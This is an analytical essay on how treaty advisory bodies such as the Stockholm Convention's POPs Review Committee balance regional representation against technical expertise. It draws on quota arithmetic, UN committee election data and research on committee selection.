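# Regional representation and technical expertise in choosing treaty advisory experts

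## What treaty advisory experts do and why their selection is disputed

A treaty advisory body is a standing group of experts that gives scientific or technical advice to the parties to a treaty, the states that have joined it. Many treaties deal with matters that change faster than diplomats can renegotiate a text, such as the chemicals on the market or the state of a fish stock. Negotiators therefore tend to put the technical detail in an annex, which the parties can amend later on a committee's advice. The parties make the decisions, but the experts' advice can lead to restrictions on what farmers and factories in other countries may use, so governments care who sits on the committee.

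In 1965 UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, set up a 15-member committee on natural resources research. Its founders wanted highly competent members who would also represent the world's regions and the relevant sciences equitably. Kohler, who studied the records in UNESCO's archives for *Science and Global Environmental Governance* (2019), found the same concern in today's committees and called the balance "elusive".

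### How expert advice changes a treaty

The Stockholm Convention, a treaty with 186 parties, covers persistent organic pollutants (POPs), toxic chemicals that break down slowly, build up in living things and travel long distances. Annex A lists the chemicals that parties must eliminate. In 2001, negotiators listed 12 pollutants across the treaty's annexes and provided for a committee of 31 experts, the POPs Review Committee, to examine further candidates. *Summary report, 29 September* (2025), from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers environmental negotiations, describes the committee's three stages of work. Members first check a chemical against screening criteria for persistence, accumulation, long-range transport and harm. They then write a risk profile to judge whether the chemical's spread is likely to do enough damage to warrant global action. If so, they evaluate possible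 controls, including the social and economic effects, and decide whether to recommend a listing.

Chlorpyrifos, a pesticide, went through all of this in under three years. The committee agreed in January 2022 that it met the screening criteria, put off the risk profile that September because some members doubted how severe the harm was, adopted the profile in October 2023 and recommended a listing in September 2024. The Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all member governments, added chlorpyrifos to Annex A in May 2025, with exemptions. Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* reported that the number of exemptions had grown from seven to 22 during the negotiations.

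The UN formally notified the parties of the change on 16 December 2025 in *Amendments to Annex A* (2025). One year after that date, the amendment binds every party that has not refused it in writing, except those that declared in advance that they would opt in to each amendment separately. Most governments therefore need to act only if they want to stay out. The parties have so far listed all 22 of the pollutants that the committee recommended, though they have been more willing than the committee to allow exemptions.

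An assessment body, such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), by contrast, reviews existing research for governments and leaves them to decide what to do about the findings. Scholars often study the two kinds of body together. Clark, Mitchell and Cash, in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define an assessment as a formal effort to assemble knowledge and publish it in a form that decision makers can use. They include both the IPCC and standing committees that recommend catch quotas to fisheries treaties. Orangias (2022), in *The Nexus between International Law and Science*, likewise uses a single category of "scientific expert bodies" and divides it into permanent and temporary bodies.

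Assessment teams and treaty committees can be grouped together for questions about membership because both rely on a limited number of experts, chosen on behalf of many governments, who must convince officials who did not do the research and often can't check it. Evidence about IPCC authors is therefore relevant to a chemicals committee, but it carries less weight there. An assessment team can run to hundreds of authors, so adding one person from a thinly represented region displaces almost nobody, whereas giving that person a seat on a committee of 31 excludes someone else. Committee members may also vote. The Stockholm experts advanced the pesticide endosulfan by majority vote at each of the three stages, so dividing seats among regions also divides votes.

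### Regional groups and personal capacity

"Region" here means one of the five regional groups into which UN member states sort themselves. According to the United Nations' *Groups of Member States*, these groups exist to help distribute seats in UN bodies equitably by geography. *Self-designated regional groups at United Nations Headquarters* currently lists 54 states for Africa, 54 for Asia-Pacific, 23 for Eastern Europe, 33 for Latin America and the Caribbean, and 28 for Western Europe and "other" states.

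The UN's regional groups follow geography only loosely. The United Nations' *Regional groups of Member States* lists Australia, Canada and New Zealand with Western Europe. The United States belongs to no group but counts as part of the Western one in elections. Türkiye takes part in two groups but counts only in the Western one for elections. The Asia-Pacific group includes Saudi Arabia, Japan and Kiribati, so a seat reserved for that group guarantees little about what its holder knows. An industrial chemist from Japan and a pesticide inspector from Kiribati would both meet the regional requirement.

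The Stockholm committee gives each regional group a fixed number of seats, from three for Eastern Europe to eight each for Africa and Asia-Pacific. According to the Stockholm Convention's *POPRC Members*, governments nominate these "government-designated experts", and the Conference of the Parties confirms them, taking account of geography, gender and the mix of expertise.

On many bodies, the experts then serve in a personal capacity, meaning that they should use their own judgment and not follow a government's instructions. For example, under the rules for a sister committee on compliance, set out in the Stockholm Convention's *Membership*, parties nominate the members and elect them by region, but the members must then act objectively and in the best interests of the convention.

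It is harder to establish how fully a government gives up influence over the expert it nominates. At the review committee's meeting in Rome in autumn 2025, Lamin Jaiteh, the Gambian member, distinguished the committee's scientific view of exemptions from the political considerations that govern the parties' decisions. Jaiteh also urged colleagues to brief their own countries' delegates on the science. Joswa Aoudou of Cameroon welcomed the parties' flexibility over exemptions that the committee had passed over despite, in Aoudou's view, "political, administrative, and scientific evidence". Neither remark is improper, but both speakers work close to a government, and an expert sent by a university or an academy might have spoken differently.

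### Credibility, legitimacy and uptake

Arguments about membership often conflate credibility, legitimacy and uptake, which don't always occur together. Credibility is an audience's belief that the advice is technically sound. Legitimacy is the audience's belief that the body was fairly composed and followed a fair process. Uptake is the use of the advice in government decisions, such as adopting a recommendation or changing a national policy.

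Credibility and legitimacy depend on what an audience believes as well as on the advisory body itself. Clark and colleagues emphasize that the same report can seem sound and fair to one government and neither to another. From their case studies, they concluded that an assessment must reach some threshold of credibility, legitimacy and relevance to the user's decisions before it has influence, and that even this is not sufficient. They also suspected that procedures meant to raise one of these qualities often lower another. They offered all these claims as propositions for others to test.

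The Rotterdam Convention, a related treaty under which countries share information about hazardous chemicals before importing them, shows that parties can accept expert advice without acting on it. Its parties have agreed that chrysotile asbestos and formulations of the weedkiller paraquat meet every criterion for listing, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) records, but they have not listed either because they lack consensus. In May 2025, days after the parties to the Stockholm Convention had agreed to eliminate chlorpyrifos, the Rotterdam parties could not agree even to share information about it in trade. Some found this contrast "especially galling", according to IISD's *BRS COPs Protect Health and Environment by Making Visible the Invisible*. Both treaties have expert committees with regional seats, and most states belong to both treaties, so the make-up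 of the committees probably does not explain the difference. Economic interests and the rules for taking decisions can block advice that nobody seriously disputes, and a better-balanced committee would not remove those obstacles.

### The case for regional seats

One argument for regional representation is that experts from different places know different things. The exemptions for chlorpyrifos, for example, cover termites in teff (a grain grown mostly in Ethiopia), pod borers on cacao and planthoppers on rice. Whether a grower has a workable substitute depends on local pests, prices and suppliers, which someone who has advised rice farmers may know better than a toxicologist in Stockholm or Ottawa.

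Members can also notice missing information. In Rome, the committee was considering brominated dioxins, a large family of pollutants that form unintentionally, for instance when people burn waste in the open. Bertin Dossa Bossou of Benin objected to the lack of information from Africa and asked for standards that would let laboratories measure these chemicals. Pointing out such gaps is useful, but it does not provide the monitoring needed to fill them. Nosiku Munyinda of Zambia also remarked on the missing monitoring data but wanted the proposal to go forward anyway, so a region should not be treated as having a single view.

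The other, instrumental argument is that governments accept advice more readily from a body in which they see themselves represented, whatever its members contribute to the text. Clark and colleagues report that many scholars of international relations expect governments to treat information from abroad as another way for powerful countries to manipulate weaker ones. A colleague from the region who took part, asked difficult questions and signed the result might reassure a ministry when a distant panel of eminent scientists would not. Clark and colleagues describe the choice as one between involving the "best" scientists and involving people with perhaps less expertise whom the relevant decision makers trust.

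These two arguments support different appointments. A Kenyan toxicologist who has spent her career in Zurich may reassure the Kenyan government while adding little knowledge of Kenyan conditions. A Danish agronomist who has worked in Ethiopia for twenty years knows local conditions but does nothing for representation. A body that wants both representation and local knowledge has to consider where candidates have worked as well as their nationality.

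### The case for selecting on expertise alone

However, wrong advice also does harm. A mistaken listing takes a useful product away from people who may have no substitute, while a mistaken refusal leaves them exposed to a dangerous one. Down To Earth notes that chlorpyrifos, for example, has been linked to impaired neurodevelopment and reduced birth size. Errors can also last. The Stockholm parties first reopened an existing listing to add an exemption in 2025, for a plastics additive that the aircraft industry uses, and many of them insisted that this must not set a precedent.

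The questions can be very specialised. Up to 4,200 variants of the brominated dioxins are theoretically possible, far more than anyone has tested. The drafters therefore used "read-across", inferring the toxicity of an untested chemical from that of a similar one. Members in Rome disagreed about whether the method was reliable here and about which variants persist in the environment. A member who can't follow that discussion contributes little and may have to defer to whoever sounds most confident.

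The second objection to regional seats is that they invite political appointments. When a regional group controls a seat, disputes within the group affect the committee. In May 2025 the Eastern European group could not agree on its nominations because two parties blocked them, although nobody had questioned any candidate's knowledge of chemistry. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that, as a result, the conferences of the Stockholm, Rotterdam and Basel conventions (Basel deals with hazardous waste) received no nominations from the group for their expert bodies. The Stockholm parties elected 15 people to the review committee for terms starting in May 2026, none of them from Eastern Europe.

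When governments nominate the members, outsiders have no good way of telling whether an objection reflects scientific judgement or government policy, so even a well-qualified member can come under suspicion. The committee in Rome put off its decision on the brominated dioxins after the members from India, China and the Maldives found the evidence unconvincing. Observers from China and Russia had also criticised the draft's reliance on modelling. A sceptic could attribute these objections to government policy, but they had a respectable technical basis, since Andreas Buser of Switzerland, who wrote the draft, conceded that the data were fragmentary.

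However, this second objection applies mostly to letting governments control the nominations, and a body can reserve seats for regions while inviting applications from anyone. Selecting on expertise alone doesn't remove politics either, because whoever decides which expertise counts can be influenced by their nationality, employer and colleagues.

### Why the conflict is a matter of degree

How much expertise a body loses by reserving seats depends first on where the experts are. Finding eight competent chemical assessors among the 54 African states should not be hard, so the committee may lose little by having to do so. The loss is greater when a few institutions hold most of the relevant knowledge. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, is a clear current example. Much of the knowledge about these systems is concentrated in a few countries and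 companies, and the members of the UN's new scientific panel on AI had to be chosen under that constraint.

The kind of expertise needed also depends on the task, which differs between stages of the Stockholm committee's work. Screening a chemical for persistence requires much the same knowledge everywhere, so the strongest specialists have the best claim to seats for that stage. The final evaluation concerns substitutes, costs and social effects, which vary by country, and a committee of excellent toxicologists from only a few countries could do it badly. Regional knowledge is a form of expertise for that stage, so the supposed trade-off between representation and expertise shrinks or disappears.

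The more governments that can refuse the experts' advice, the more technical quality it could be worth giving up to win their confidence, provided that a seat on the committee does win it. UNESCO's 1965 committee advised only the agency's director-general, so it could in principle have worked with any members the director-general trusted. The Stockholm Convention's experts need a conference of 186 parties to adopt their advice, and most of those parties can later opt out. Under the Rotterdam Convention, a few determined governments can keep a chemical off the list for years.

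## How seats are divided among regions

Article 19 of the Stockholm Convention requires the parties to appoint experts in chemical assessment or management "on the basis of equitable geographical distribution" and leaves the details, including the number of seats for each region, to the Conference of the Parties. When the parties set up the review committee in 2005, they adopted a geographic quota, which is a binding number of seats for each region: eight each for Africa and Asia-Pacific, seven for Western Europe and others, five for Latin America and the Caribbean, and three for Eastern Europe. Because the conference set these numbers by decision, the parties can change them at a later meeting without amending the treaty.

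### Quotas and balance criteria

A quota can also give every region the same number of seats. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), an assessment body, has a 25-member expert panel that oversees its scientific work. Each of the five UN regions fills five seats, so the 23 states of Eastern Europe have as many seats as the 54 of Africa.

Seats can instead be allocated according to the number of parties in each region, which favours the large groups. Some bodies mix the two approaches. On the UN's Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the regions share 15 of the 18 seats equally, and the other three go to regions according to how much their number of parties has grown.

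The Convention on Biological Diversity has a looser rule for the temporary technical groups that support its scientific body. Each group may have at most 15 experts, and whoever chooses them must have due regard to geographical representation. This is a balance criterion, which sets no number of seats for each region. Three experts from each region would comply, and six from Western Europe with two or three from each other region probably would too. The selectors can therefore fill a group on coral reefs with the best coral specialists, but a region that ends up with a single expert cannot cite a required number of seats if it complains.

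### Dividing thirty seats among 193 states

Suppose a new body has 30 seats and all 193 UN member states have joined its treaty. The Western group has 29 members if it includes the United States, as it does in UN elections.

An equal split of the 30 seats gives each region six. A proportional split multiplies each region's share of the 193 states by 30, which gives Africa 30 × 54/193, or 8.39 seats. Under the largest-remainder method, each region first receives its whole number of seats, which uses up 28 of the 30. The other two go to the regions with the largest fractions, Eastern Europe (0.58) and the Western group (0.51).

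| Region | States | Equal split | States per seat | Exact share | Proportional split | States per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 6 | 9.0 | 8.39 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 6 | 9.0 | 8.39 | 8 | 6.8 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.58 | 4 | 5.8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.13 | 5 | 6.6 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 6 | 4.8 | 4.51 | 5 | 5.8 |

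Under the proportional split, four of the 30 seats change regions. Africa and Asia-Pacific gain two each, Eastern Europe loses two, and the other regions lose one each. The last seat depends on whether the United States joins the treaty. If it stayed outside, the Western group's fraction would drop to 0.38 and the group would lose its fifth seat. Africa and Asia-Pacific would then tie for that seat, and the parties would have to break the tie, for example by drawing lots.

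The same arithmetic shows that the Stockholm committee's quota is neither equal nor proportional. Dividing its 31 seats in proportion to UN membership would give nine each to Africa and Asia-Pacific, five to Latin America and the Caribbean, and four each to Eastern Europe and the Western group. The Western group actually has seven, three more than its share, while Africa, Asia-Pacific and Eastern Europe each have one fewer than theirs.

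Neither split accounts for population. India has more than a sixth of the world's people and would get about five of the 30 seats if they were allocated by population. It shares the six or eight Asia-Pacific seats with 53 other states. If states took strict turns within their regions, India and Kiribati would each hold a seat in one term out of nine under the equal split and about one out of seven under the proportional one. Sweden would hold a seat once every five or six terms.

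Regional groups don't have to rotate their seats among member states. Asia-Pacific could send an Indian, a Chinese and a Japanese expert every time, but 51 states would then compete for the remaining three to five seats. A balance criterion is better for large countries because it doesn't limit how many seats their region can hold. Selectors who want to limit any one country's presence can add a cap by nationality, as the UN did for its AI panel.

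### The dispute over human rights committees

UN member states have argued over whether quotas should replace a criterion of regional balance in filling the committees of 10 to 23 independent experts that monitor the main human rights treaties. In December 2008, with most Western states opposed, the General Assembly adopted resolution 63/167, which encouraged the parties to the treaties to consider regional quotas. A report by the High Commissioner for Human Rights (United Nations, 2009) sets out the scheme, in which each regional group would receive a share of every committee's seats in proportion to the number of its states that had joined the treaty. The shares would adjust as more states joined, without a treaty amendment each time.

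Supporters of quotas could point out that nearly all the committees already had a duty to consider geography, yet the results were lopsided. According to the High Commissioner's report, the Western group had a larger share of the members than of the parties on all nine committees. On the committee for migrant workers, it had one of the 37 parties and one of the ten members.

The committees' chairs considered the resolution in July 2009. They acknowledged some gaps, including the absence of any African or Asian member on the torture prevention subcommittee, but did not endorse quotas. They replied that the treaties already govern elections and that the choice belongs to the parties. In their view, states should weigh geography together with independence, gender, legal systems and professional background. The High Commissioner likewise recommended only that states apply the existing provisions.

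Some object to quotas in principle, because members serve in a personal capacity and formally represent no region, and because a quota could exclude a stronger candidate just because the region's seats were full. The resolution itself called for personal capacity and recognised competence, and its supporters evidently saw no conflict between these criteria and a quota.

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights already reserved seats by region, but the Human Rights Committee did not. Both had 18 members and a similar spread of parties, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows each committee after its 2008 election.

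| Region | Human Rights Committee: share of parties | Seats, no quota | Economic and social committee: share of parties | Seats, with quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 30.9% | 6 | 30.4% | 4 |
| Asia | 19.7% | 2 | 20.9% | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 14.2% | 1 | 14.6% | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 17.3% | 3 | 17.1% | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 17.9% | 6 | 17.1% | 4 |

The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which has a regional quota, was only one seat away from a proportional split. On the Human Rights Committee, which has no quota, the Western group had about three more seats than its proportional share. The quota may not explain the whole gap, because these figures cover only one election for each committee and the electorates differ. The UN's Economic and Social Council elects the first committee, and the parties to the treaty elect the second.

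Still, Africa had fewer seats with the quota (four) than without it (six). The regions share most of the reserved seats equally, which puts the largest groups at a disadvantage. Governments that want more African experts should therefore be careful about which quota they ask for.

Without quotas, the overrepresented and underrepresented regions also varied from committee to committee. Latin America and the Caribbean had 19% of the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child but only one of the 18 committee members. On the new committee on the rights of persons with disabilities, Asia had 8% of the parties but a third of the members.

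The disability committee also shows how proportional quotas can become outdated as more countries join a treaty. Its treaty had only 25 parties at the time of the first election, ten of them Latin American or Caribbean. A strict proportional rule would have given that region about five of the 12 seats, which would have been too many once the rest of the world joined. This is presumably why the Assembly wanted automatic revisions.

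These committees are only partly comparable to technical advisers because they have a quasi-judicial role, assessing whether governments are keeping their obligations. Under several of the treaties, members should come from a range of legal systems, since familiarity with different legal traditions is part of being competent to judge. Legal tradition has no bearing on a technical question such as how quickly a pesticide breaks down. Independence from governments also matters more when experts are judging governments.

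The elections are much more alike. On both kinds of body, governments usually nominate their own nationals, and they vote under an instruction to consider geography. The 2009 figures are therefore decent evidence that an instruction without set numbers can leave large and persistent gaps, but they don't show whether closing those gaps would improve the advice.

### How the seabed commission grew

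Governments that can't agree on how to divide the seats can also create more of them. The International Seabed Authority, through which states control mining on the seabed beyond national waters, relies on a Legal and Technical Commission to review applications and assess environmental effects. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the commission 15 members and allows the Authority's Council to enlarge it. The commission's only geographic rule is a balance criterion, which requires that "due account shall be taken of the need for equitable geographical representation".

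The commission has always had more than 15 members, with 23 in its first term and 41 in the current one (2023 to 2027). Hassanali, Gaebel and Harden-Davies (2025) found in *Considerations in the set up and functioning of the Scientific and Technical* that governments always nominated more candidates than there were seats. The Council preferred not to vote and repeatedly failed to agree on a regional balance, so it elected every candidate.

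When every nominee becomes a member, the regional balance depends on who nominates. Africa had six members in 2007–2011, three in the next term and ten in the current one. Eastern Europe once had one member out of 24. The Western group's share has fallen from eight of 25 seats (32%) in 2012–2016 to nine of 41 (22%).

Some of the growth was useful. The Authority signed its first exploration contract in 2001 and now has 31, so the commission has far more to do. But Hassanali and colleagues attribute the expansion mainly to politics, and they cite commission reports suggesting that the commission worked effectively with 24 members. They also argue that a larger body costs more, coordinates less well and makes it easier for individual members to leave work to others. Hassanali has served on the commission and the article draws on other members' experience, so it is well informed about the commission's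 work. But members may not judge their own effectiveness impartially, so the claim that 24 was enough deserves some caution.

A large commission did not guarantee the right mix of disciplines either. Earlier commissions had too few environmental scientists, even though the commission has to assess the environmental effects of mining. Before the election for the current term, the Authority told governments what expertise it needed and which fields were underrepresented, and more environmental scientists then won seats. The commission also grew from 30 to 41 members at that election, which may account for some of the improvement. Publishing a list of needed expertise is still an easy remedy, and it leaves each government free to choose its own candidate. Only ten of the 41 members are women, and no member has yet had expertise in the traditional knowledge of Indigenous Peoples.

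### What the high seas treaty has taken from this

The agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, often called the high seas treaty, entered into force on 17 January 2026. Its Scientific and Technical Body will review proposals for protected areas in the open ocean and develop standards for environmental impact assessments. Article 49 provides for multidisciplinary expertise, including expertise in traditional knowledge, as well as gender balance and equitable geographical representation. It doesn't specify the body's size, so the parties face the same problem that the seabed Council failed to solve.

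Hassanali and colleagues propose that the parties set the number of seats for each region before nominations begin. In a body of 25, each regional group would put forward five qualified candidates, and the Conference of the Parties would elect them without a vote. If a group nominated more than five, all the parties would choose among its candidates by ballot. If a group could not find five, its unused seats would pass to other regions. Hassanali and colleagues would also reserve separate places for experts in traditional knowledge, because they doubt that governments would nominate them unprompted.

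The ballot would settle some of the disputes that a fixed quota leaves to the regional group. In 2025, blocked nominations left the Eastern European group without new members on the Stockholm committee. Under this proposal, if a group nominated too many people, all the parties would vote on them, and if it nominated nobody, its seats would go to other regional groups. Obstruction would therefore hurt the government responsible, but also every other state in its region.

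Governments have not settled on this model. The African Group's *AG statement on Model ToR for Scientific and Technical Body (STB)* (August 2025) asked for a body open to all parties, like the scientific bodies of the biodiversity and climate conventions. Such a body would have no fixed number of seats to divide. However, the group also wanted dedicated seats for the least developed countries and small island states, which would mean little if every party could take part. On expertise, its position was close to the seabed lesson. It wanted nominations based on merit and a list of needed disciplines that the parties would review before each election.

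The commission preparing for the treaty's first conference held its last session in March and April 2026. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026) records that the commission forwarded a draft with the membership numbers still in brackets, meaning that governments had not agreed on them. Under the draft, each subsidiary body would have at least two members from every regional group, plus one each from small island states, least developed countries and landlocked developing countries, for a minimum of 13. In a body of 25, the other 12 seats would not be reserved for any region, and only a balance criterion would govern them.

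This compromise is sensible because it guarantees every region a place while leaving room to fill gaps in expertise. The three extra categories tend to give more of the guaranteed seats to regions where countries in those categories are most common. An expert from Malawi, for example, could qualify for a seat reserved for Africa, for landlocked countries or for the least developed countries. The draft also lists suitable qualifications, as the African Group had wanted.

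Agreeing on the total number of seats looks harder. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that many delegates wanted the Scientific and Technical Body to be as large as possible. One regional group preferred 20 to 30 members, with the option of adding 12 later. That would allow up to 42 members, one more than the seabed commission has now. Size and regional split together also determine who can block advice, because the draft requires a two-thirds majority when members can't reach consensus. With 25 members, nine could block a recommendation. If each region had five seats, any two regions could block one together, but no region could do so alone.

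States also disagreed over who should nominate members from Indigenous Peoples and local communities. One group of states wanted these peoples and communities to nominate their own members through the seven socio-cultural regions that the UN recognises for Indigenous Peoples, not through governments. These regions are separate from the five regional groups, so the body could have two systems of regions at once.

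Membership of the treaty now matters as well, because only parties may nominate experts. By late October 2026 the treaty had 104 parties, 22 of them African, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026). Africa has 28% of the UN's members but 21% of the treaty's parties. If 30 seats were divided in proportion to the number of parties, Africa would get about six, compared with eight if every state had joined. A fixed minimum per region protects a group whose governments are slow to ratify, although those governments can't nominate anyone until they do.

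The first conference is scheduled for 11 to 22 January 2027 in New York. Governments have not agreed whether it can elect the experts as well as adopt the rules, and the Institute for Security Studies warns that the body might not be formed until the second conference. The draft rules would make the early conferences annual, so the delay would be about a year. The scientists' letter in the Marine Conservation Institute's *Scientists Call for Effective BBNJ Protected and Conserved Areas* (2026) urges the parties to establish a "diverse, knowledgeable" body at the January meeting.

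## What a regional quota costs in expertise

A regional quota lowers a committee's expertise when it gives a region more seats than the region's candidates would win on merit. The size of the loss depends mostly on how many candidates the region has per seat, and a simple model gives a rough estimate.

### Average expertise under a quota

Suppose 1,000 people are willing to serve on a 20-seat panel. Each has an expertise score, measured in standard deviations from the mean. The scores follow the same normal distribution (the bell curve) in every region, so no region has better experts on average than another. About one candidate in six scores above 1, and one in 44 scores above 2. The panel's quality is the average score of its members.

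If the selectors take the best fraction p of a large pool, the people they choose have an average score of

φ(z) / p

where z is the cut-off, meaning the score that a fraction p of the candidates exceed, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point, e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). With no quota, the selectors take the best 20 of 1,000, so p is 0.02. The cut-off is 2.054, the height of the curve there is 0.0484, and the panel's average is 0.0484/0.02, or about 2.42.

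If a quota reserves ten of the seats for a region with 100 of the candidates, the selectors take the best tenth of that region's candidates and the best ten of the other 900, and the panel's average drops to 2.19. If the region has only 20 candidates, the selectors have to take half of them, and the average drops to 1.73.

| Reserved seats | Candidates in the region | Average of reserved members | Average of other members | Panel average |
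|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.06 | 2.49 | 2.38 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.19 |
| 5 | 20 | 1.27 | 2.52 | 2.21 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.80 | 2.66 | 1.73 |

These large-sample approximations are slightly too high for small pools. The best ten of 20 people would average about 0.77, not 0.80. With a correction for pool size, the three main results become roughly 2.41, 2.17 and 1.70, so the comparison hardly changes.

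The loss of expertise grows faster than the number of reserved seats. A region with 100 of the 1,000 candidates would win two seats on average without a quota. Reserving five seats for it lowers expertise by only 0.04, but reserving ten lowers it by 0.23, because each additional seat goes to someone lower on the region's list and displaces a stronger candidate from elsewhere.

A quota that matches each region's share of the candidates barely lowers the panel's expertise. If five regions each had 200 candidates and four seats, the panel would consist of the top 2% of every region and would again average about 2.42, with a small loss of about 0.04 because one region will sometimes have five outstanding people and another only three. So neither an equal split of seats nor one in proportion to the number of states necessarily lowers expertise much. The loss depends on how closely the split matches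 the distribution of candidates.

Finding more candidates can therefore be as useful as changing the quota. If the region with ten reserved seats went from 20 candidates to 100, the panel would recover about two-thirds of the expertise it had lost to the quota.

Two of the model's assumptions are doubtful, and they may bias its estimates in opposite directions. The first is that scores have the same distribution everywhere. If the region's candidates averaged half a standard deviation lower, perhaps because they had worked with poorer laboratories, ten reserved seats would lower the panel's average by a further 0.25. The second is that selectors can see how expert people are, when in practice they see publications, job titles and references. If those indicators had a correlation of 0.5 with real expertise, selectors would choose a less expert panel even without a quota, so the quota would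 make less difference. Every figure in the table would halve, and reserving ten seats for the region of 100 would lower the panel's average by about 0.11.

### Adding a minimum standard

Suppose every member must also score at least 2. Only about 23 of the 1,000 candidates do, barely enough to fill the panel even without a quota. A region with 100 candidates would have about two who qualify, and the chance that it had ten is around one in 10,000. It would need about 440 candidates to expect ten qualified ones. A region with 20 candidates would more likely than not have none who qualify.

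The selectors therefore can't fill ten reserved seats with qualified people from a region of 100. About a third of the time, they couldn't fill even two. They could leave seats empty, or give them to other regions, as Hassanali and colleagues propose for the high seas treaty's scientific body. Or they could lower the standard to about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean for the region of 100, and to the mean for the region of 20.

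I would expect most conferences of governments to lower the standard quietly, since an empty seat is visible and a weak appointment often isn't.

### When members' knowledge overlaps

An average score gives a committee as much credit for its fourth toxicologist as for its first. A committee that has to decide whether farmers can do without a pesticide may care more about how many kinds of relevant knowledge it has. Take five invented candidates for a panel of three:

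| Candidate | Region | Score | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | North | 2.8 | Toxicity, persistence |
| B | North | 2.7 | Toxicity, persistence |
| C | North | 2.5 | Toxicity, long-range transport |
| D | South | 1.9 | Rice pests, prices of substitutes |
| E | South | 1.8 | Toxicity, persistence |

Selecting by score gives a panel of A, B and C, with an average score of 2.67 and three of the five subjects covered. Reserving one seat for the South replaces C with D. This lowers the average to 2.47, but the panel then covers four subjects, including the two relevant to what farmers would do without the pesticide.

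The gain comes from what D knows. If D were unavailable, the reserved seat would go to E, and the panel would do worse on both measures, with an average of 2.43 and only two subjects covered.

Selectors who cared about coverage from the start would pick A, C and D, who cover all five subjects, without a quota. Whatever the selectors' objective, a quota only removes options, so it can't improve on the best panel they could have chosen without it. It helps when they would otherwise have chosen badly, for instance because they ranked people by publications or didn't know what rice farmers' advisers know. Many selection processes seem to me to have such flaws, but the case for a quota on grounds of expertise depends on them.

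### What researchers have proved about the loss

Computer scientists study this problem as committee selection with diversity constraints. *Multiwinner Elections with Diversity Constraints* (Bredereck, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2017) defines the "price of diversity" as the score of the best committee divided by the score of the best committee that satisfies the constraints. In the model above, this ratio for ten reserved seats is 1.10 if the region has 100 candidates and 1.40 if it has 20. However, the ratio depends on where the scoring scale starts. Adding ten points to every candidate's score would reduce the 1.40 to 1.06 without changing anything about the candidates.

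In general, a rule can lower a committee's score by any factor, because it can force the selectors to take people who contribute nothing. But Bredereck and colleagues showed that when a committee must be split evenly between two groups, the best balanced committee scores at least half as much as the best committee chosen without that rule. This holds if adding a member never lowers the score, and if the amount a new member adds never increases as the committee grows. Coverage meets both conditions, since a second toxicologist adds less than the first. So does a simple total of members' scores, provided that none is negative.

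With two groups and equal quotas, one way to meet the quota is to take the best unrestricted committee, remove the least useful members of whichever group has too many, and fill their seats from the other group. At worst, everyone came from one group and half of them have to go, but the more useful half must be worth at least half of the total. The quota halves the committee's value only if the other group's candidates add nothing. With five regions holding equal quotas, the same reasoning guarantees only a fifth of the original value, which is what would remain if a single region had all the useful experts. These worst-case bounds are too loose for a treaty body to estimate how much expertise it would lose under its own quota.

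If a committee's score is the sum of its members' scores, and the only quotas are for regions or for countries within regions, selectors can find the best committee by filling the seats one at a time. At each step they choose the strongest remaining candidate who still leaves the quotas attainable. Adding gender quotas requires a more complex method, but a computer can still find the best committee quickly.

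With a third independent set of categories, such as discipline, even checking whether any committee satisfies all the rules is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast for every large case. *Committee Elections with Candidate Attribute Constraints* (2024) found a similar boundary in a related model, where the problem is easy only under tight limits on how many attributes each candidate has and how the constraints combine them.

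This matters less for a body of 30 members, because the number of categories is small and a computer could handle them. The practical problem is that nobody chooses all the members together. If each of the five regional groups separately picks its strongest candidate, all five may pick toxicologists.

Requirements can also interact. In a two-seat example from *DiRe Committee* (2021), the best pair scores 17 and satisfies voters in both states, but both members are men. Requiring a mix of genders lowers the best score to 13, and the resulting pair includes none of the smaller state's winning candidates. Requiring representation of both states as well lowers it to 12. In this example, then, the regional requirement lowers the best score only when the gender requirement also applies.

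Böhm, Bredereck and Fluschnik (2026), in *Maximizing Index Diversity in Committee Elections*, instead set a minimum total score for the committee and look for the most diverse committee that reaches it. This seems a better way to present the choice to governments, because they would have to state how much expertise they would give up. In the model above, a conference willing to accept an average of 2.38 could reserve five seats for the region of 100, which would get about two on merit alone.

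### Can a diverse group beat a group of the best?

So far, a quota has at best corrected for a poor measure of what a panel needs, but a well-known result appears to support a stronger case for one. Hong and Page (2004) argued in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* that a randomly chosen group can beat a group of the best individuals. According to *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise*, the US Geological Survey has cited the work, and a brief to the US Supreme Court used it to support diversity in the armed forces.

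Their evidence came partly from a simulation, in which they placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A problem solver was a list of three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. It checked the points those distances ahead of its current position, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of the three was higher. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when no solver could find a higher value.

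With steps of up to 12 places, a group of ten randomly chosen solvers reached an average value of 94.5, against 92.6 for a group of the ten best. With steps of up to 20 places, the averages were 96.1 and 93.5, so the random group's lead grew from 1.9 to 2.6 points. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. In groups of 20 the lead shrank, partly because the 20 best solvers were more varied than the ten best.

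But the solvers differed very little in ability. In one run, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing a group at random sacrificed very little individual ability. A panel would lose much more if a region had to fill half the seats from 20 candidates.

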